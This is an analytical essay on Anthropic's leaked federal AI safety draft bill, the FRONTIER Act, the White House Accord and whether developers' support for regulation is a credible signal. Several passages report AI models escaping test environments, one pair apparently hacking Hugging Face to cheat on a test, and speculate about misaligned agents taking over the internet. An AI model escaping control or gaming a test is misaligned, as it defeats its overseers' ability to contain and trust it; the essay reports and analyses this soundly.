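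The framework was firmer on state laws, which it said Congress should override only with a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published alongside it, called for a blocking power that went beyond any existing proposal in Congress. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios judged that the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

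The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the timing as deliberate. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares, while Congress was negotiating a deal that would override state AI laws in exchange for online safety legislation.

### The draft and the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists other sponsors from both parties and shows the bill waiting in committee. This support makes the bill a realistic standard for what Anthropic could have asked for, but doesn't show that it would pass.

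| | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophe, defined in line with SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Who can block it | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | The Commerce Department, by its own order | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
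| Evaluators | Published standards and possibly licences | Licensed by Commerce | Registered with Commerce, but certify themselves |
| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law as strong as the framework | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overridden on the same subjects; states also barred from suspending models over catastrophic risk |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of which developers are covered; possibly wider rulemaking | Commerce writes the rules and reviews them | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

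The harm thresholds attracted attention because they sound high. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu, noted that no publicly known AI accident had reached them. But the draft's test concerned the risk of future harm, so past accidents can't show how often the government could use the power. The figures came from California law and also appear in the FRONTIER Act.

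The leaked draft covered fewer causes of danger than the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, under the draft, the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The *FRONTIER Act* also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that commit acts such as extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

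### Blocking a dangerous model

The larger difference is what happens after someone discovers a danger. Both texts give an evaluator 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce can then suspend the model on a preliminary finding, and can skip the usual notice to the developer if the danger is too close to wait. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), this preliminary order lapses after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary needs new findings to renew it. The developer can demand a fast hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

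Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to win in court before it could block the model. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either of them, and would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

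The order of events matters because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the government suspends a safe model for 45 days, the developer loses money and customers lose a tool they may rely on. If a dangerous model stays available during the legal dispute, someone may use it to do harm that no later ruling can undo. The FRONTIER Act accepts more suspensions of safe models to reduce the risk of such harm, whereas Anthropic's draft accepted more of that risk to avoid suspending safe models.

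Stanciuc reported that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act also makes Commerce's orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe, so this provision was not necessarily a special favour to developers. But Anthropic's draft went further by also restricting state legislatures and courts. Calvin concluded that it probably made a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law. If he was right, a bill meant to create a power to block models would, on this point, have protected the public less than passing no bill.

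### Evaluators, state laws and updates

Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who had doubted the legality of the June restrictions, focused on the evaluators. Because they could certify themselves, he expected them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Anthropic had described the same danger in its framework as "evaluator shopping", and had suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. But its draft bill contained no licensing or standards that would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

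Critics also disliked that the draft bill let developers pay their evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act too lets developers pay the auditors who check that they follow their own safety plans, but it gives evaluators a stronger reason to be strict with clients. Commerce must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator found the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

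Hashim found the two texts mostly alike on state law. Both would override the frontier safety provisions of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, but preserve other state laws, such as those that protect children. However, the FRONTIER Act offers a stronger federal system in return.

That system can also change. Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and would review them at least once a year. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, praised the bill for leaving technical standards to licensed specialists instead of fixing them in law. But the FRONTIER Act isn't fully flexible either. Commerce may raise the computing and spending thresholds that determine which developers the law covers but may not lower them, even if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

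Anthropic's draft would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or safe models. It would also have overridden the state laws, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules, and Congress had taken years to pass anything. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI developers, said that a law overriding the states should at least create a federal regime that could evolve. Hashim added that Clark had recently said AI systems might be fully able to improve themselves as early as 2027. A company that expects AI to advance that fast has little reason to want rules that only Congress can update.

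The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credited it with good provisions on developers' security, and with ways to handle both models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. 陈 reported that it also protected whistleblowers inside the laboratories, a protection that Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention. These additions would have put real duties on Anthropic, but they would not have made up for a weak blocking power, because better security does little about the risks of a model that its developer has decided to release.

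### The company's changing account

陈 reported that, on the day of the leak, a spokesperson defended the draft as an expression of the June framework and said Anthropic had been lobbying on that basis in Washington and the states since June. The company soon retreated. In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described it as "on the defensive". The critics included Alex Bores; Public First had spent millions to support his campaign for Congress.

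Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that weekend. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced much of his statement. Cimino said that congressional staff had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that his team had shared a translation of it with a few offices. The draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as slowing the pace of development were too new to put into legal language.

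He conceded most on state laws. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft overrode state laws because some members of Congress wouldn't vote for a bill that didn't.

Cimino defended the court petition. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, but he agreed that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that Commerce could never meet it. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He added that even workplace law lets the government get a temporary court order without warning the employer. Cimino also said it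 was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds.

Mowshowitz accepted that nobody circulates a bill containing everything they want, but he thought a draft shows legislators what a company will settle for. If Anthropic, the developer best known for safety, offers weak terms, a legislator who wants stronger ones has to explain why they are asking for more. The draft could therefore do damage even if nobody introduced it.

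Amodei gave his own account on 7 December, in a post prompted by another criticism from Bullock. Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety laws and that it was time to judge them by their actions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said that his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, that the preemption language was too broad, and that he had not read the text. He maintained that Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed.

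华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news service, gives more of Amodei's reasoning. He took final responsibility for the mistakes, but said he hadn't read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to members of Congress and probably published the text. The post drew nearly 1.9 million views. Many users now asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law at all, and some suspected him of trying to suppress open models.

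Over seven weeks, Anthropic went from defending the draft as its published policy to describing it as an overreach that its chief executive had never seen. The accounts can be reconciled, since a spokesperson might have defended the draft before anyone senior compared it with the framework. But each account distanced the company further from the draft after criticism had grown, and outsiders can't check whether Amodei read it.

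### What Anthropic had asked of the states

Amodei contrasted the draft with his work on SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the bill would have required a yearly audit by an outside firm and let the state Attorney General seek penalties. According to 华尔街见闻, Amodei said that the other large companies hated the bill and that he expected a veto unless at least one of them was neutral. He personally wrote several alternative designs for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, drafted most of Anthropic's letter requesting amendments, and called the governor.

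In that letter, Anthropic asked legislators to rely on deterrence instead of enforcement before any harm occurred. The state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, but would not dictate how to prevent them. The legislature adopted many of the changes, and in August 2024 Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Some supporters of the original bill thought Anthropic had weakened it. Still, the letter was public, so anyone could compare it with what the company said elsewhere.

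Amodei wrote that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic worked in private for stricter bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also believed it had played a key part in Illinois, whose law he considered the strongest in the country. If he is right, Anthropic lobbied privately for tougher rules, which is the opposite of what the leaked draft suggests. His account needs confirmation from legislators in those states, because he gave it while defending himself.

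Anthropic helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois, and then circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden them. The framework allowed for this only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework demanded, and the draft was weaker.

### Was it commercial interest?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $183 million a day, so a 45-day order suspending a model responsible for a quarter of its sales could cost it about $2 billion in revenue. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to prefer a law that required a judge to weigh its losses before the government could restrict its products.

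Commercial interest also explains the rules on evaluators and state laws. Lenient audits are cheaper and less likely to delay a release, and a company would rather deal with one government than fifty. Hashim thought the draft read as if business interests had won out over safety concerns, and Mowshowitz said something similar about the blocking power.

This is a different commercial motive from the one Sacks alleged. 陈 argued that the established companies could adapt to the draft most cheaply, while newcomers would have to pay a lot to enter the market. But 陈 also thought the framework's thresholds would cover only five companies, and auditors competing on price would not make entry expensive. As with SB 53, Karpf's worry that the rules would be too light fits the draft better.

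### Was it fear of the government?

By October 2026 the administration had penalized Anthropic in February and again in June. Hashim thought the draft was plainly the work of a company that had been targeted by a "capricious executive branch" and now wanted to protect itself. He quoted Mowshowitz's judgment that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

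Suppose a sincere developer values a blocking power at 6 if officials use it properly and at −4 if they use it to punish companies they dislike. If the developer thinks the chance of misuse is 10%, the power is worth 5 to it. If a series of penalties raises that estimate to 60%, the power is worth nothing to it, even though it fears AI as much as before. Political retaliation can therefore reduce a law's value for safety as well as raise the cost of supporting it.

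The dates support this explanation. Anthropic had already suffered the February penalties when it published the framework on 10 June. The framework included safeguards against political favouritism, but it still gave legislators the option of letting an agency act first in an emergency. The Commerce Department's restrictions followed on 12 June. The draft that reached Congress kept the court petition and, by Chen's account, would not have taken a model offline immediately even when every condition was met.

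Other evidence counts against it. Anthropic was resisting pre-harm enforcement as early as 2024, under a different president, so the penalties can't have created that resistance. Cimino said that the draft left the government's export controls and national security powers in place. Officials had used those powers against Anthropic, and a company driven mainly by fear of a repeat would have tried hardest to limit them. But his assurance is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspensions by any other agency, so the draft may have protected Anthropic more than he suggested.

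Fear also explains some provisions better than others. It would explain the demanding court procedure, and perhaps why the draft denies Commerce the power to write standards or license evaluators, since a hostile secretary could use either power against one company. It doesn't explain why state courts and legislatures should lose the power to suspend a model, because the officials who had punished Anthropic were federal. Anthropic could also have protected itself with less harm to safety. The FRONTIER Act's short time limits and fast hearings guard against abuse, and the equal treatment rule in Anthropic's own framework would too.

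### Was it poor internal control?

Amodei's explanation is plausible because the draft contradicted the framework so openly. A company trying to deceive people would hardly have published a warning about evaluator shopping in June and then given several offices a bill that invited it. Admitting that he hadn't read the draft was also embarrassing for someone who calls AI law one of the most urgent subjects in the world.

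But if the drafting team had only been careless, some of its mistakes should have made the law stricter than the framework, and the ones critics found mostly made it looser. Anthropic also employs the people who wrote the draft to tell Congress what the company wants. Even if they misunderstood Amodei, their text shows what they thought Anthropic would accept, and the spokesperson who first defended it seems to have thought Anthropic would accept it too.

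Poor control probably explains why nobody compared the draft with the framework before it left the company. Commercial interest best explains the draft's treatment of evaluators and state laws. The penalties probably affected the blocking provisions, although Anthropic's position in 2024 suggests that they strengthened an existing preference. If the penalties did affect those provisions, they changed what Anthropic asked for but did not stop it from seeking regulation. The signalling test misses this response because it treats support as a choice between backing a law and staying out. A developer under pressure can keep its reputation as a supporter of regulation while quietly asking for less. Judging whether retaliation works therefore requires comparing successive drafts, starting with the revision that Cimino promised, as well as counting endorsements.

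## What the signal tells once rival developers ask for regulation too

How much a company's endorsement reveals depends partly on how many other companies endorse the same thing. In September 2025, Anthropic was the only major developer backing SB 53. A year later, Amodei said the industry should slow down, and within nine hours the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had agreed.

### Positions and treatment in 2025

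OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener and said it supported federal regulation. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI similarly asked California to accept European or federal commitments in place of its own rules. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice and was already working with a federal agency, so under that proposal it could have satisfied California with commitments it had already made. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without making AI safer.

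Opponents of SB 53 softened their tone after Newsom signed it. Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased with the path towards harmonization with federal rules, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). GovTech named both companies among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. Trade groups that counted some of the developers as members had asked for a veto. Google and xAI did not endorse the bill.

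The White House treated the companies differently too. Trump invited the heads of Google and OpenAI to the September dinner that Amodei missed, and Sacks attacked Anthropic a month later. In 2026 OpenAI got a Pentagon contract as Anthropic lost its standing there, and Google and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. A separating equilibrium would look like this, with the one company that backed the law having trouble with officials while the companies that stayed out did well.

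Five companies are too few to establish a pattern. Suppose that none of them cared about safety and that each had an independent one-in-five chance of backing the bill for some other reason, such as marketing. There would still be about a 41% chance that exactly one backed it. Anthropic would be the most likely to back it for marketing reasons, because safety is its brand, but also the most likely if it were sincere. The difference in how officials treated the companies is also hard to interpret, because officials had several other grievances against Anthropic and the worst penalties followed from the dispute over military use.

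The bill was also a weak test of whether a developer's support is credible. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* presents it in the headline as acceptable to developers, and the statements from Meta and OpenAI suggest that it was. Anthropic stood out by speaking up before the governor had decided.

### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI publicly changed its position before Amodei published his September essay. In July 2026 two of its models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. The next month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and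 to follow stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

This was a specific request about an existing statute, so it is better evidence than general praise for regulation. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests the duties would be more expensive than publishing a safety framework. But OpenAI was already paying for those safeguards, and a legal requirement would make its competitors pay too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could become a "moat" if they eventually covered smaller developers, though he thought they might also be necessary. The case for suspecting regulatory capture is therefore at least as strong here as it was for Anthropic's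 endorsement of SB 53.

OpenAI's president had meanwhile helped fund Leading the Future's campaign against state AI laws. Alex Bores, one of its targets, thought that OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because developers were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown him what a group of misaligned AI agents could do. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

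He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models could, so an extra year or two would be useful. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
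- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law restricts such agreements.
- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. The other steps required cooperation.

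Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them had time to negotiate terms, and their short posts committed them to very little.

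Congress was also unlikely to act on their words soon. Two days later, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described consensus on federal AI regulation as almost unimaginable that year. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. A developer that privately opposed regulation could therefore endorse it with little risk of having to obey it.

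### The White House Accord

On 29 September, a year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the Accord, developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

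- internal monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Developers should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments.

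The Accord is voluntary and imposed no new legal duties on its signatories, though they accepted that Congress might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and refusing to sign would have meant snubbing him in front of the whole industry. Sincere and insincere developers would both sign under those conditions, so signing is almost no evidence of sincerity.

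They signed the same Accord but interpreted it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. But Zuckerberg also called it "a start", according to *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026), so that phrase doesn't distinguish Anthropic from Meta.

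| Developer | SB 53 in 2025 | Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | Accord, 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it before it passed | Published by its chief executive | Signed |
| OpenAI | Lobbied against it; polite after it became law | Altman agreed the same day | Signed |
| Google | Did not endorse it | Hassabis agreed the same day | Signed |
| xAI | Did not endorse it | Musk agreed the same day | Signed |
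| Meta | Opposed it; polite after it became law | Not among the same-day supporters | Signed |

### Supporting an idea and supporting a bill

The statements of 30 November varied in how much they asked for. Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles, from risk assessments to a government power to hold back models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. He also took positions on two disputed legal questions, both of which Mowshowitz (2026) quoted and supported in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a developer from lawsuits. His company's leaked draft from six weeks earlier would have overridden state laws on frontier safety.

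The other leaders were less specific. According to VandeHei and Allen, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said that "there is no path forward without regulation".

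A bill is a harder test of a developer's support than a principle because it specifies who must comply, what compliance costs and who can punish violations. Companies that all want human control of AI may disagree about whether a regulator should be able to suspend a model for 45 days. The FRONTIER Act had already given developers a text to support or try to amend, but none of the statements VandeHei and Allen quoted endorsed it. Amodei's outline is more useful to legislators than his rivals' principles, but the draft bill showed how much an outline can change when a company's staff turn it into legal language.

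### Did the political cost fall?

The rivals may have changed position because backing regulation had become less politically risky. Anthropic's relations with the White House improved in September, when Trump dined with Amodei and invited him to the summit, but they soon soured. On 24 October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that officials were "once again disgruntled" with Anthropic. Republican senator Bernie Moreno had written to Amodei complaining of "panic-inducing commentary", and people in both parties wanted AI executives to stop talking about catastrophe and build their products safely.

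The officials were mostly angry that Amodei had attended the September gathering without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites, not that the company supported a law. Anthropic told them about the incidents on 8 October and published a post the following evening. It said it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. The officials' complaint about the draft bill was that Anthropic had proposed something it usually opposed and then retreated. Curi therefore shows that warning about AI and handling incidents badly still hurt a developer politically in October, but is weaker evidence that endorsing a bill did.

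The bigger change was that Anthropic was no longer the only developer facing hostility. By October the Federal Trade Commission was developing an investigation of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and politicians were criticizing Altman as well as Amodei. Suppose that officials can inflict a total loss of 5, split equally among the developers that back regulation. As in the earlier example, let the private gain be 3 and the safety value 4. A developer that backs regulation alone expects to lose 5, so it does so only if it is sincere. The next one expects to lose 2.5, less than the private gain, so it joins whether or not it cares about safety. With four backers, each loses 1.25.

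Officials would find it harder to shun every leading developer than to shun one. As more developers asked for regulation, each could therefore face less political punishment, even if officials grew more irritated with the industry as a whole. A developer that expected others to join before the punishment became serious might also ask first without being sincere.

### Did the danger rise, or the private gain?

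Another explanation is that the developers had become more afraid of their own models. A company that thought the danger remote in 2025 might have seen no safety benefit in SB 53, then changed its mind after its models attacked another company. Its support for regulation would then be sincere, though late. OpenAI's conduct gives this explanation some support. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had better security, and Altman said that the company would delay selling shares to the public because it had too much safety work to do.

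Both decisions have less flattering interpretations. Delaying the share sale did not cut OpenAI off from investors, since it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Basu noted that OpenAI introduced products meant to work more independently on the day of the Accord, and the New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. The hacking may have made OpenAI more worried, but it also gave the company more reason to appear so.

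Developers certainly had more to gain themselves from supporting regulation than before. Data centres were unpopular, the midterms were approaching and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argued that the companies' heavy spending could be the real reason they wanted to slow down.

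Suppose two developers must each spend $10 billion on a new model just to keep up with each other. If neither builds one, each saves the money and keeps its customers. If only one holds back, it loses customers worth $15 billion. A developer with no interest in safety would refuse to stop alone but would welcome a rule that stopped both. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a reason his plan was practical, but it also makes support for the plan less informative about whether a developer cares about safety.

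The rivals' agreement weakens one version of the regulatory capture charge, because OpenAI, Google and xAI would be unlikely to support rules they expected to help Anthropic at their expense. They could still support rules that protected all four companies from smaller competitors.

The timing doesn't show which motive mattered most, because the Hugging Face incident made AI seem more dangerous and also made support for safety more profitable. Agreeing with Amodei also carried little risk, because in his September essay he asked rivals to support a general direction rather than a specific bill. Someone who thinks the other developers were insincere in 2025 therefore has little reason to change their mind based on what those developers said in September.

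### Whether early support still tells more

Suppose that once regulation is popular, sincere developers endorse it with probability 0.95 and insincere ones with probability 0.8. An observer who sees a developer endorse it should then raise the probability that the developer is sincere only from 0.5 to about 0.54. A refusal should change the estimate more, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2. When almost every developer supports an idea, observers learn more from a developer that refuses to endorse it, or that objects to a bill that would enact it.

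Early support is therefore better evidence than late support only if the early supporter expected a higher cost. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before its rivals did, but at a modest expected cost. It may also have gained more by going first, because the only company backing a bill gets all the credit for being responsible. OpenAI could not have earned the same reputation by agreeing with Amodei a year later.

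Anthropic's June framework and its July donation to Public First Action are better evidence than its endorsement of SB 53 that its support for regulation is credible, because they came after the February penalties and before its rivals asked for regulation too. The weak draft bill that followed in October makes the framework less convincing, because an observer has to judge the two requests together.

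Late support isn't evidence of insincerity either. A sincere company should change its mind when the evidence changes, and OpenAI had more direct evidence of danger in August 2026 than it had a year earlier. Its reversal on SB 53 also had some downside for the company, because people could now ask why it had lobbied against the law.

### Acts that cost something without a law

A developer can also restrain itself while Congress does nothing. This is a harder test in one respect, because it immediately puts the developer at a disadvantage that its rivals don't share. On the evening of the day Amodei published his September essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, adding that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

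Anthropic has since done some of what he asked. In October it agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, then reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company had invited METR's researchers in. Letting outsiders publish this finding in the month of a share sale was risky because it confirmed what safety campaigners feared. But investors may have liked it, since they were also paying for fast improvement.

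Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommended that a federal law require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is 16% to 23% as long. If a new model made research 20% faster (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would forgo the equivalent of 2.8 days of work, and a 90-day wait would forgo 18. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting immediately on its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap to pressure from investors and competition. A sincere company could reasonably refuse a longer wait unless its rivals had to wait too, but so far Anthropic gives up little by waiting.

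The delay to its next model looks like a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

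Some of that effort benefits the company directly. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which protects its models from theft as well as protecting the public. Outsiders also can't tell when Anthropic would have started training if it had cared less about safety. Embedded evaluators could check whether it had the computing power and staff ready in November, which is one reason their access is more useful than another public statement.

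Investors did not punish the company either. Anthropic announced the delay 12 days after it had priced its shares, too late to affect the offering price. The shares rose 15.9% that day, adding roughly $260 billion to its market value. The delay may not have caused the rise. Anthropic also disclosed that day that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind future encryption standards, which investors could take as a sign of how capable its next products would be.

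Many safety campaigners were unimpressed. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. These critics mostly dispute whether Anthropic's restraint is adequate, and a company can make real sacrifices for safety and still do too little.

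Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. An extension would be more informative than the first six weeks, particularly if OpenAI or Google had released a stronger model by then and Anthropic was losing customers to it.
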